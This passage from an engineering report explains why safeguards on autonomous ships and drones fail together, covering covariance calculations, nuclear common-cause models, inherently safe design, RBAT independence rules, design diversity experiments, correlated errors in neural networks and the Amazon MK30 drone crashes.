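P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to do badly in the same conditions, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. If the two safeguards are of the same kind, the covariance equals the variance, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. The weather-proof third safeguard in the ship example has zero covariance with the other two, so the product rule is correct there.

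When the covariance is negative, two safeguards fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose, again with invented figures, that day and night are equally long. An ordinary camera misses a boat with probability 0.01 by day and 0.19 at night. A thermal camera misses it with probability 0.15 by day, when the sun has warmed everything to similar temperatures, and 0.05 at night. Each averages 0.10, so the product rule gives 0.01 for any pair. Two ordinary cameras both miss the boat with probability 0.0181, and two thermal cameras with probability 0.0125. An ordinary camera and a thermal camera both miss it with probability 0.0055, a little over half the product rule's figure.

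Littlewood applied this result to hardware and drew general advice from it. If a designer has two different types of component and no reason to prefer a pair of one to a pair of the other, a mixed pair is better on average than either matched pair. With three types and five places, using two, two and one is better than using three, one and one. He concedes that negative covariance may be very rare in practice. It seems especially unlikely in a storm, where spray covers ordinary and thermal cameras alike, so diversity reduces the covariance without making it negative.

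*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes two limits to the advice to use diverse safeguards. A very different second safeguard may be much less reliable, and that loss can outweigh the gain from diversity. The advice also applies only to systems in which one working safeguard is enough; in a two-out-of-three vote, diversity can make the system less reliable.

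A voting system can fail more often with three different sensors than with three copies of one sensor. Suppose rain, glare and fog each occur 1 per cent of the time, never at the same time. Sensor A always fails in rain and glare only, B in rain and fog, and C in glare and fog. Each sensor fails 2 per cent of the time, and so does a vote among three copies of A. But a vote among A, B and C fails 3 per cent of the time, because two of the three sensors fail in each condition. A designer who adds a different kind of sensor to a voting system therefore has to check which pairs fail together in each condition.

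### How far to trust the figures

The calculation needs numbers that are hard to get. Each safeguard's chance of failing in a storm matters most, and the calculation squares it. If that chance is between 0.1 and 0.5, the chance that both safeguards fail is between 0.0002 and 0.005, a 25-fold range.

A safeguard's failure rate in storms is in one respect easier to measure than its rate in fair weather, because failures in storms are common. If a safeguard fails in 30 of 100 independent trials, its true chance of failure is probably between about 0.21 and 0.39, which narrows the chance that the safeguards fail together to between 0.0009 and 0.003. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate that testers need about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a failure rate is no worse than 0.001. But the chance that the safeguards fail together hardly depends on the fair-weather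 rate.

Getting 100 independent trials in storms is difficult. A hundred encounters during one night count as far fewer, because they share the same wind, rain and dirty lens. Detection scores from road tests don't translate directly into the chance that a ship's safeguard fails.

The assumption that safeguards fail independently within a condition is also doubtful. "Heavy weather at night" includes both moderate and violent gales. Suppose each safeguard fails with probability 0.1 in half of those hours and 0.5 in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of both failing rises from 0.0018 to 0.0026. An analyst can split the condition more finely, but each part then has fewer trials. Finer splitting also doesn't remove some shared causes, such as a power cable that feeds both safeguards and gets wet.

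Littlewood, Popov and Strigini separate the two sources of dependence. One covariance term comes from differences between the conditions on the analyst's list, and the other from whatever the safeguards still share within each condition. They expect the second term usually to be positive too, so they suggest that regulators treat a result like 0.0018 as a claim limit, meaning that a designer may not claim a lower figure without further evidence. Two safeguards can't fail together more often than either one fails, so in this example the true figure is at most 0.00698, about four times the claim limit.

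The method is more dependable for comparing designs than for showing that a ship meets a numerical target, because some comparisons don't depend on exact figures. In the ship example, storms account for nearly all the double failures, so an engineer who doubts every number can still be confident that adding a third safeguard that fails less often in storms is better than duplicating an existing one.

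### What nuclear regulators do, and what ships would need

Nuclear regulators have some of the longest records of common-cause failures. In *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts 341 such events from 1989 to 2021, about ten a year across the country's reactors.

The NRC uses the alpha-factor model, a refinement of the beta-factor model in which a shared cause can disable some copies but not others. The parameter αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail. Suppose a database holds 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, and one pump failed in 95 of them, two in 3 and all three in 2. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02. If each pump fails with probability 0.01, the chance of losing all three to a single cause is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Other combinations, in which all three fail independently or only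 two share a cause, add only about 0.000005.

Few component types have enough events of their own for this. The NRC therefore starts with a broad estimate from all component types between 1997 and 2015, then adjusts it using the particular component's record from 2006 to 2020. This is a Bayesian update, in which the initial estimate shifts more when there is more new evidence. The NRC acknowledges that such a broad starting point can make the result too high or too low. For now, it recommends separate starting points for pumps, valves, strainers, emergency diesel generators and other equipment wherever common-cause failures contribute much to the risk.

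The method is of limited use for a ship in a storm because its estimates combine all causes, from poor maintenance to extreme weather. The NRC has tried estimating each cause separately but generally advises against relying on the results, partly because the data will understate a cause that strongly tends to make components fail together but has rarely occurred. The NRC's plant models may, however, include extra terms for equipment that is especially exposed to its surroundings, such as cooling-water screens that seagrass can clog.

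The method also covers mainly similar components within one system. The NRC does not model common causes across different systems and calls this omission "nonconservative", meaning that it can understate the risk. Different types of equipment do sometimes fail together. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed on both electric and steam-driven feedwater pumps. The method would therefore leave out almost all of the combined effect of a storm that weakens the cameras, the satellite link and the steering.

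One of the NRC's rules would transfer well to autonomous systems. When one component fails and a test shows that its twin still works, analysts may not conclude that the two had no chance of failing together. A shared cause often leaves the second component working, so the test would usually succeed even if there was one. Likewise, if a ship's radar keeps working in a gale that blinds its cameras, analysts could not conclude that the gale had no chance of disabling both.

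Autonomous ships have no comparable record, but Littlewood shows that they may not need one for each design. His method needs only data that link each failure to a type of component and an environment, and these data can come from different systems. If a type of component has failed r times in n uses in some environment, he estimates its chance of failure there as (r + 1)/(n + 2). For a camera that failed on 3 of 12 stormy nights, the estimate is 4/14, or about 0.29. The analyst then weights each environment by how often the new ship will meet it. A camera's storm record from a ferry in Norway could inform the design of a cargo ship for the Bay of Biscay if the waves, rain and mounting are similar.

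For this to work, operators would have to record successes as well as failures, since a list of incidents gives r but not n. Each entry would need the wave height, rain, visibility and light at the time, and the state of every other safeguard. Without the states of the other safeguards, an analyst can't check whether safeguards fail together more often than the conditions alone explain. IMO's experience-building phase would be a natural time to collect such records. Until they exist, many designers will have to rely on scoring schemes that avoid probabilities, or on ranges as wide as those above.

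## Inherently safe design

Inherently safe design removes or reduces a danger instead of adding a device to control it. The chance that a storm will make all of a ship's safeguards fail matters only if there is a danger for them to control. A ferry with no petrol on board can't have a petrol fire, even if salt spray has ruined every smoke detector.

### Kletz and the chemical industry

Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the British chemical company ICI, set out the idea of inherently safe design in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to the magazine CEP (2012). Three years earlier, a chemical plant at Flixborough in England had exploded. NSPE, an American engineers' association, records that temporary piping failed, 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour escaped and 28 people died.

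Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that such plants hold so much flammable liquid because each pass through the reactors converts only a little of the raw material, so most of it has to be recirculated repeatedly. In *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, Murphy and Ackroyd (2024) blame the explosion mainly on poorly engineered piping, but add that a smaller stock, a lower temperature or a more distant control room would have made it much less severe.

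Kletz describes four ways to avoid a hazard. Designers can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less dangerous form, or eliminate the equipment or operation that creates the danger. For example, waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. If a valve sticks open, the excess gas doesn't dissolve, so the water can't receive an overdose.

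*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) uses lawn mowers to show how inherently safe design differs from other kinds of protection. A string trimmer is inherently safer than a rotary mower because it has no blade. The metal deck over a mower's blade is a passive protection, because it works without sensing anything or moving. A switch that stops the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active, and a rule about wearing safety shoes is procedural. Kletz distinguishes inherent safety from passive protection, which is often mistaken for it. A material that doesn't burn needs no fire insulation, which requires no power but can fall off or be left off after workers remove it.

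### The order of preference for machines and ships

ISO 12100, the general standard for the safety of machinery, has three steps. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, defines them roughly as follows:

1. Inherently safe design eliminates hazards or reduces their risks by changing the machine's design or operating characteristics, without guards or protective devices.
2. Safeguarding uses guards and protective devices against whatever the first step can't reasonably eliminate or sufficiently reduce.
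3. Information for use, such as signs, signals and instructions, tells users about the machine.

An earlier edition, ISO (2003), explains that design comes first because measures built into the machine's own characteristics are likely to remain effective. Even good safeguards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

For ships, Kvinnesland and colleagues give a longer order in RBAT: inherent safety, preventing failures, the function's own means of detecting and correcting faults, independent mitigation, and finally operational restrictions. Paragraph 7.10 of the MASS Code also starts with eliminating hazards.

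### Why this helps against shared causes

An absent hazard needs no sensor, software or electricity to control it, so a storm has nothing to disable. The effect is also visible in the earlier calculation of two safeguards that fail together with probability 0.0018. If H is the harm that follows when both fail, the expected harm is:

0.0018 × H

Halving H halves the expected harm in every kind of weather. To achieve the same with better safeguards, engineers would have to cut each one's failure rate in storms from 0.3 to about 0.21.

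Weather can still change the physical property that makes a design safe. A ship with a low centre of gravity rights itself after a wave without any computer or motor, whereas a quadcopter drone falls as soon as its motors stop. But if spray freezes on the ship's upper works, the extra weight raises the centre of gravity and makes the ship less stable. Kletz describes a comparable case from industry, in which engineers copied a plant that relied on natural convection but set the floors 10 feet apart instead of 8, which stopped the flow. Designers therefore need to check what an inherent protection depends on and whether any foreseeable condition alters it.

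### People, cargo and weight

The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* quotes another of Kletz's sayings, "People who are not there cannot be killed." A crewless cargo ship applies this principle by removing the people who could drown on board. Keeping people away from a machine can also apply it, if distance alone protects them. A fence does not meet that condition because it is a guard, and neither does a route that avoids a bathing beach, because it protects swimmers only while the ship's navigation works.

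A ship designed to carry no passengers or dangerous cargo can still harm people. Kvinnesland and colleagues note that the worst outcome for such a ship is typically a collision, which may kill people on other vessels. Kayaks are a particular concern because they may not show up on radar, in which case no radar-based alarm will sound.

For a drone, the simplest measure is low weight. The energy of a moving object is:

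E = ½ × m × v²

where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. A 250-gram drone that falls at 15 metres a second hits the ground with about 28 joules. A 10-kilogram drone would probably fall faster, and at 30 metres a second it would have 4,500 joules, 160 times as much. The light drone needs no parachute and no sensor to trigger one, although its propellers can still cut someone.

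### What a lower speed changes

*Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems* (Dittmann and Blanke, 2022) describes the GreenHopper, a battery-powered autonomous harbour ferry for 25 passengers. It weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 8 knots, or 4.12 metres a second. If it hits a quay at that speed, the impact energy is ½ × 15,000 × 4.12², or about 127 kilojoules.

Its stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before it starts to brake and the distance it covers while braking:

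d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Suppose the ferry takes t = 3 seconds to detect an obstacle and reverse its thrusters, then decelerates at a = 0.3 m/s². Both figures are invented.

| Speed | Energy against a quay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 knots | 127 kJ | 41 m |
| 5 knots | 50 kJ | 19 m |
| 4 knots | 32 kJ | 13 m |

Halving the ferry's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and its stopping distance to about a third. If heavy rain cuts the sensors' detection range for a kayak to 30 metres, the ferry can still stop in time at 4 or 5 knots, but at 8 knots it would hit the kayak at nearly 5 knots.

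Only the reduction in energy is fully inherent. The stopping distances hold only if the sensors detect the kayak and the thrusters have power, and a storm can interfere with both.

Reducing the ferry's mass would reduce the damage if it hit the quay, but would barely reduce the harm to a kayaker. When two vessels collide and move on together, the energy available to do damage is ½ × (M × m ÷ (M + m)) × v², where M and m are their masses and v is the speed at which they meet. For the ferry and a kayak that weighs 100 kilograms with its paddler, this is about 840 joules at 8 knots. Halving the ferry's mass lowers this energy by less than 1 per cent, while halving the ferry's speed lowers it to 210 joules.

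Even a slow collision can drown a paddler or pull them into a propeller. In an RBAT example, limiting speed to 5 knots reduces the worst result of a collision with another ship to injuries, but a collision with a small craft could still kill several people.

### When software enforces the limit

The same limit of 5 knots can belong to any of three categories, depending on what enforces it.

| What keeps the ferry at 5 knots | Category | What could defeat it |
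|---|---|---|
| A motor too weak to go faster | Inherently safe design | A following current, or a bigger motor fitted later |
| Software that limits the motor | Safeguard | A programming error or a wrong speed reading |
| A rule for the master ashore | Operational restriction | A mistake, or a lost link |

A software speed limit depends on correct software and measurements. If the limit applies only inside the harbour, it also depends on the ferry's estimated position. An error in that estimate could then send the ferry towards the quay and lift the speed limit at the same time. A separate limiter in the motor's electronics would avoid this shared dependence on position, but it would still be a safeguard rather than an inherently safe design.

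The 2010 edition of ISO 12100, which Standards Malaysia adopted unchanged as *Safety of machinery* (2012), lists control systems under inherently safe design. The 2025 draft moves the requirements for them to the chapter on safeguarding. A speed limit in software fits better there, because the motor can still drive the ferry faster if the program fails. Engineers also use "inherent" loosely. Dittmann and Blanke apply it to software features that isolate faults, which are valuable but add protection without removing a hazard.

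A weak motor also has limits, because it restricts the ferry's speed through the water, not over the ground. At 4 knots with a 3-knot current behind it, the ferry approaches a fixed quay at 7 knots, with about three times the kinetic energy it would have in still water. Its closing speed with a kayak drifting in the same current is still 4 knots.

Operational restrictions differ from inherent design because somebody or something has to observe them. Fail-safe design differs because it determines what happens after a failure. A crane brake that springs shut when the power fails is fail-safe, but the load still hangs overhead. Ritz, Loewe and colleagues, in *By-Design Risk Mitigation for Large Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles (UUVs)*, give an example that combines inherent and fail-safe design. A slightly buoyant underwater vehicle needs no power to rise to the surface when it shuts down, but it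 then drifts, and a ship may run into it.

### Objections

Removing one hazard can create another. A smaller motor limits a ferry's speed, but a slow ship steers badly in a storm, and a weak motor makes this worse. A hull's resistance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a motor sized for 4 knots provides about a quarter of the thrust of one sized for 8. In a gale, the ferry with the smaller motor might be unable to keep off the rocks.

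Hendershot argues that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, so designers have to assess each hazard separately. He gives the example of refrigerators, whose early coolants were often toxic or flammable. In the 1930s, manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, which turned out to damage the environment. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, but in amounts as small as 120 grams. Whether a ship can use a weak motor depends on its route. A weak motor may suit a ferry that never leaves a sheltered harbour, but an ocean-going ship needs more thrust and will have to rely on safeguards to control its speed.

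Another objection is that safer machines are less useful. A ferry slowed from 8 knots to 4 takes eight minutes instead of four to cross one kilometre, so the operator needs two ferries to carry the same number of people. Together they spend twice as many hours in traffic. If collisions rise in proportion, but each has a quarter of the energy, the total impact energy over a year still falls by half. A cost-benefit test might still not justify the second ferry.

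Kletz argues that inherently safer plants are often cheaper, because smaller stocks need smaller equipment. But companies were slow to adopt one of his main examples, a compact rotating machine for distillation. It could halve the cost of the distillation equipment, but the saving was small compared with the cost of the whole project, and managers didn't want to risk delays with unfamiliar technology. Shipowners may hesitate over an unusual hull for the same reasons.

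Inherently safe design can't remove every hazard, and Kletz calls his own suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Some hazards come from the machine's purpose, since an excavator has to dig and a tanker has to carry oil. Designers can sometimes achieve the purpose another way. Hendershot suggests, not very seriously, that sheep are an inherently safer way to cut grass. More often, designers can only reduce the hazard, for example with a smaller excavator, and guard against what remains.

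### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) legally requires manufacturers to follow the same order of steps. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through inherently safe design, then protect against any risks that remain, then inform users. The Regulation covers machines such as driverless tractors and warehouse trucks, but not seagoing ships.

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Some older guides give 14 January, which IBF Solutions lists as corrected. Machines already on the market under the old directive may remain on sale.

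Another law, in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the EU regulates artificial intelligence in machinery. According to EUROGIP, an act due by 2 August 2028 will add the technical requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to go through two separate assessments.

The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles nearby, or both. Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

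Fences and sensors both belong to the second of ISO's three steps, but fog affects them differently. A fence around a field keeps people away from a driverless tractor in any visibility. On an unfenced field, the same fog could weaken both the tractor's sensors and its supervisor's camera view. A lighter, slower tractor would do less harm if the sensors and the supervisor both failed to notice someone.

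## What makes a mitigation layer independent

Designers can rarely remove every hazard, so they add mitigation layers against the rest. Two layers protect much better than one only if a single cause can't easily disable both. Giving layers separate names and separate cabinets doesn't show that they are independent in this way. RBAT therefore sets tests for each layer and limits how many a designer may count.

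### RBAT's five tests

An analyst lists the proposed measures, then checks each one against five tests set out by Kvinnesland and colleagues:

- A measure has functionality if its design and intended use make it effective. A radar alarm that sounds when a boat is 100 metres away fails this test on a ship that needs 800 metres to stop.
- It has integrity if it is available, intact and dependable in the expected circumstances.
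- It has robustness if it keeps working after the unsafe condition has begun, despite any disturbance or damage. An anchor winch on a deck that waves are sweeping may not.
- It has independence if it survives both the initiating event and the failure of other measures.
- It has workable human involvement if the people it relies on can detect the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in time.

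Analysts judge each measure as either independent or not. If they have evidence that a measure fails any test of independence, they remove it from the risk calculation and record the reason. They can reconsider it when the design is more mature. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend being strict early, because removing a measure late in the project may leave the designer with an unacceptable risk.

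A system's own fault detection does not count as an independent layer, because the same software flaw can cause a failure and disable the code that should have detected it. For example, one program might overwrite memory that the fault detector uses, or occupy the processor for so long that the detector never runs.

A mitigation measure can work and still make the next one less effective. *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) defines a mitigation measure as one not adversely affected by the actions of earlier measures. Slowing the ship in poor visibility, for example, weakens the steering that a later evasive turn would need.

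### Four perspectives on dependence

To look for hidden dependence, analysts examine each measure from four perspectives. The examples here apply them to the crewless cargo ship.

| Perspective | What analysts look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Shared hardware or software | A thruster controller fails and the ship veers off course. The collision-avoidance system orders a turn through the same controller. |
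| Environment | Outside events that cause the problem and also impair the measure | Heavy rain hides a boat from the lidar and weakens the satellite link that the master ashore needs to intervene. |
| Structure | Ways in which systems rely on each other or interfere with each other | A wave lifts the propeller out of the water, and the motor's protection cuts its power just as the ship needs to turn. |
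| Mechanisms | Common requirements, design or implementation | Two companies write image-recognition software from a specification that describes only boats with lights. Both programs miss unlit boats. |

Shared parts are usually the easiest source of dependence to find because they appear on the drawings. Structural dependence can be harder to see when every part works as designed, as the engine protection did on Viking Sky.

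Analysts can also overestimate dependence. Two programs on one computer normally count as dependent, but some certified safety controllers keep programs from interfering with each other's memory and timing. Kvinnesland and colleagues accept that such controllers can run tasks of different importance on the same hardware.

### Two rules of credit

One of RBAT's rules is that a designer can count a second layer towards the ship's safety only if it could cope with the original event even if the layer before it achieved nothing.

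Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a ship whose computer is holding it in position when its thrusters suddenly drive it away. The first response is to bypass the computer and control the thrusters by hand. If that fails, the thrusters are still pushing, and the next layer has to deal with a ship under power. Dropping an anchor might hold a drifting ship in shallow water, but a designer could not count it as a mitigation layer here without showing that it would work at speed.

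The other rule limits credited layers to the number of independent ways of detecting the problem, because extra ways to stop a ship don't help if nobody notices it is heading for a rock. For navigation problems, the number of credited layers also can't exceed the number of independent supervisors. A supervisor is a person or software that watches a function and can intervene, and it must be separate from the system that performs the function.

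One person may make the decision in several layers, provided that a different supervisor detects the danger in each. An operator who responds to a radar alarm and also watches video can therefore belong to two layers, but an operator who has only the video belongs to one, even with several controls for responding.

In a worked example, a ship has no valid voyage plan and may run aground. The designers propose three measures. The navigation system can turn or stop the ship when the grounding- and collision-avoidance system detects danger. An operator ashore can do the same after looking at the cameras, radar and chart. The electronic chart can sound a grounding alarm for the operator, and the navigation system stops the ship if the operator doesn't react.

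Kvinnesland and colleagues give credit for only two of the three mitigation layers. They leave out the chart alarm because it may share causes of failure with the avoidance system, and they recommend a closer study of the position data, digital chart and echo sounder. In crediting the other two, they also assume that errors can't spread from the voyage-planning system to the navigation system. If that turns out to be wrong, the analysts have to check the result again.

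### A fishing boat by day and in a storm

Now suppose the ship's navigation software has chosen a course that leads into a small fishing boat. There are three layers:

- A collision-avoidance system on its own computer uses lidar and cameras, and can order a turn.
- A separate radar unit sounds an alarm ashore, and the remote operator stops the ship.
- The remote operator watches a second set of cameras and stops the ship on seeing the boat.

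| Layer | Calm day | Storm at night |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system | Detects the boat | Rain and spray weaken the lidar, and the cameras have little light |
| Radar alarm | Detects the boat | Echoes from waves may hide the boat, and the alarm may arrive late or not at all |
| Operator watching cameras | Sees the boat | The picture is dark and smeared, and may freeze |

By day, the ship has three means of detection and three supervisors, so a designer could take credit for all three layers. At night in the storm, an analyst would have good reason to disqualify the collision-avoidance system and the operator's cameras. The radar alarm might still qualify against a container ship, whose echo stands out from the waves, if the link keeps working. There may be no layer that qualifies against the fishing boat.

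The drop from three layers to zero is easy to miss because the equipment has not changed. RBAT's register of measures has a field for limits such as sea state, visibility and time of day, but someone has to fill it in and then assess the stormy night as a separate case. An analyst who assesses "ocean passage" as one case may qualify all three layers with calm weather in mind.

RBAT also allows both of the operator's layers to depend on the satellite link. It lets several layers share a system that is in continuous use, such as thruster control, because people know whether the system is working and analysts examine its failure separately. Kvinnesland and colleagues reason that such a system is more likely to fail alone than at the same time as something else. This reasoning is fair for a worn bearing, but it doesn't hold for a storm that both hides the boat and weakens the link.

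The designers could let the ship stop itself when the operator doesn't answer an alarm. This removes the need for a link. Under RBAT, however, software that performs the failed function can't be part of any mitigation layer against that failure, so the navigation software that chose the bad course can't order the stop. The automatic stop would need another computer, and the radar would still have to detect the boat.

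### Functional and design diversity

Engineers use "diversity" to mean two things, which protect against different causes of failure. Functional diversity means solving the same problem in different ways. For example, a ship can find its position from satellites and from an inertial system, which measures its own acceleration and rotation. Design diversity means building the same function more than once, with different components or programmers.

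Design diversity helps against a coding error or a faulty chip, which probably affects only one of the designs. It does little against a mistake in the requirements. If the specification omits unlit boats, several teams can follow it correctly and all produce programs that miss them. A radar does not rely on the boat's lights, so it offers functional diversity that another camera program does not. Kvinnesland and colleagues add that the computer that compares or merges the diverse outputs can become a shared point of failure.

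In June 2020, a China Airlines Airbus A330 touched down at Taipei and lost all three primary flight control computers almost at once. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes became unavailable, and the crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. No one had observed this problem in more than 8.7 million flight cycles with the software.

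The Airbus A320 has two dissimilar types of flight control computer with different processors. On one flight before 1993, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type stopped, because their batch contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The other type took over. Heat is a common cause of failure that also worries designers of autonomous ships, and in this case using dissimilar computers prevented it from stopping all of them.

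Separate teams do not guarantee independent designs. When Boeing tried using several teams for an earlier aircraft project, the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. For the 777, Boeing relied mainly on three different processors and their compilers. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that design diversity cannot be relied on to protect against shared software failures. Airbus seems to have taken a similar view, since it treated dissimilar software as an extra precaution and did not lower its quality standards for any version.

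### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of design diversity. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million further test cases.

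Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of the tests. But more than one version failed in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 130 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, with far more than 99 per cent confidence.

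Some of the shared mistakes were natural ones. Several programmers independently took the same shortcut of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but a computer that treats nearly equal numbers as equal can get a different one.

By these counts, a single version failed about 700 times in a million on average. A majority vote among three versions, averaged over every possible group of three, failed about 37 times in a million. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed about once. Using diverse versions therefore cut the failure rate by a large factor, about 19, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

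Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, among them Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles. They objected that the students' development process was not rigorous enough and that better methods would have prevented many of the common faults. In a reply published in 1990, Knight and Leveson argued that they had tested whether versions fail independently and had never claimed that the method was useless.

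Ashmore and colleagues accept part of the objection, noting that the main studies used students or hobby programmers, including a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. None of the studies examined software developed under a process like the one used for aircraft. A stricter process should leave fewer faults, but it may also make the versions more alike, because programmers with the same training and coding rules have fewer ways to solve a problem. The 2006 study found that the benefit of using several versions shrinks as each version becomes more reliable. The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply the factor of 19 to a ship, but it doesn't justify assuming independence.

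### Shared errors in neural networks

Image-recognition software on an autonomous ship is usually a neural network, which learns from examples. Two companies that train their networks separately may still use similar pictures, and both may have few pictures of small boats at night.

Researchers can measure how far two networks share their errors by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce. If network 1 is right with probability p₁ and network 2 with probability p₂, independent networks would be both right or both wrong in this share of cases:

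c = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

The error consistency of two networks is κ = (o − c) ÷ (1 − c), where o is the observed share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and c is the share expected if their errors were independent. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when both networks fail on exactly the same pictures. Suppose two boat detectors are each right 90 per cent of the time, so c is 0.82, and o is 0.94. Then κ is about 0.67. The detectors disagree on 6 per cent of pictures, so each errs alone on 3 per cent and both err on 7 per cent. Independent detectors would both err on only 1 per cent.

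Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used this measure in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) on networks that classify images. They found that networks with very different architectures made remarkably consistent errors, while the consistency between networks and people was little above chance. This supports keeping a person among the supervisors, since a person is likely to misjudge different pictures than a network does, but a person does not help when the picture is too dark for anyone to see the boat.

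More recently, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

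These figures come from text questions, not radar echoes or images taken through wet lenses, so they can't be applied to ships. But they are a reason not to assume that a network from another supplier is an independent check. To check this, a shipbuilder would have to run both networks on the same recordings, including some from storms, and count how often both fail to detect the same boat.

### Amazon's delivery drones

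On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at a test range in Oregon. Each drone cut power to all six of its propellers, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Nobody was hurt.

In its probable-cause statement, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the loss of engine power to an improper altitude indication caused by a recent software update (RecallCheck, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). The NTSB told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" (DroneDJ, 2025). Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents and traced the altitude error to faulty lidar readings.

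The weather's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The official record lists visual flight conditions, which can include light rain. The crashes are therefore solid evidence of a shared software fault, but it is doubtful that they show a failure caused by rain.

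Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs underneath that moved when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the drone registered a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. If so, the switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading in the air, since neither would have moved.

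The evidence that Amazon removed the switches comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg, not from the NTSB's finding. Amazon called the report misleading, but its spokesperson also said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, so Amazon does not seem to dispute the removal. It objected to the idea that the old system would have prevented the crashes. It maintains that the MK30 is safer than the MK27 and that regulators validated its design.

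The switches had been a good example of functional diversity, because they detected contact while the lidar measured distance. But they were not independent of each other, since mud could jam both, and the two jammed switches could then outvote a correct lidar. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that they might have been removed because the MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens.

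After the crashes, Amazon changed the altitude system to use several sensor inputs, and the Federal Aviation Administration approved its updates in March 2025. Amazon had also found that dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings. If the added inputs are all optical, dust might affect them together, so the type of sensors matters as well as the number. Amazon declined to describe how the system works.

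### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

Some critics doubt that adding layers is the right approach. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions between parts and leave little time to recover. Safety devices add more parts and interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, metal plates added as a safety measure came loose and blocked coolant flow, and some of the fuel melted.

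The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundancy can make a system less safe. A backup can introduce a fault that brings down the whole system, people may neglect a task because they expect somebody else to do it, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. For example, after a ship's collision-avoidance system has worked a thousand times, a remote operator might watch the cameras less closely, even when supervising only that ship, and the shipowner might send it out in worse weather.

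Adding a layer can increase the total risk, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose each layer independently fails in one in ten dangerous encounters, but also has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing an accident, perhaps by stopping the ship in another vessel's path. The total risk is about 10.2 per cent with one layer, 1.4 per cent with two and 0.7 per cent with three, but it rises to 0.81 per cent with four. If the layers tend to fail together, the best number of layers may be less than three.

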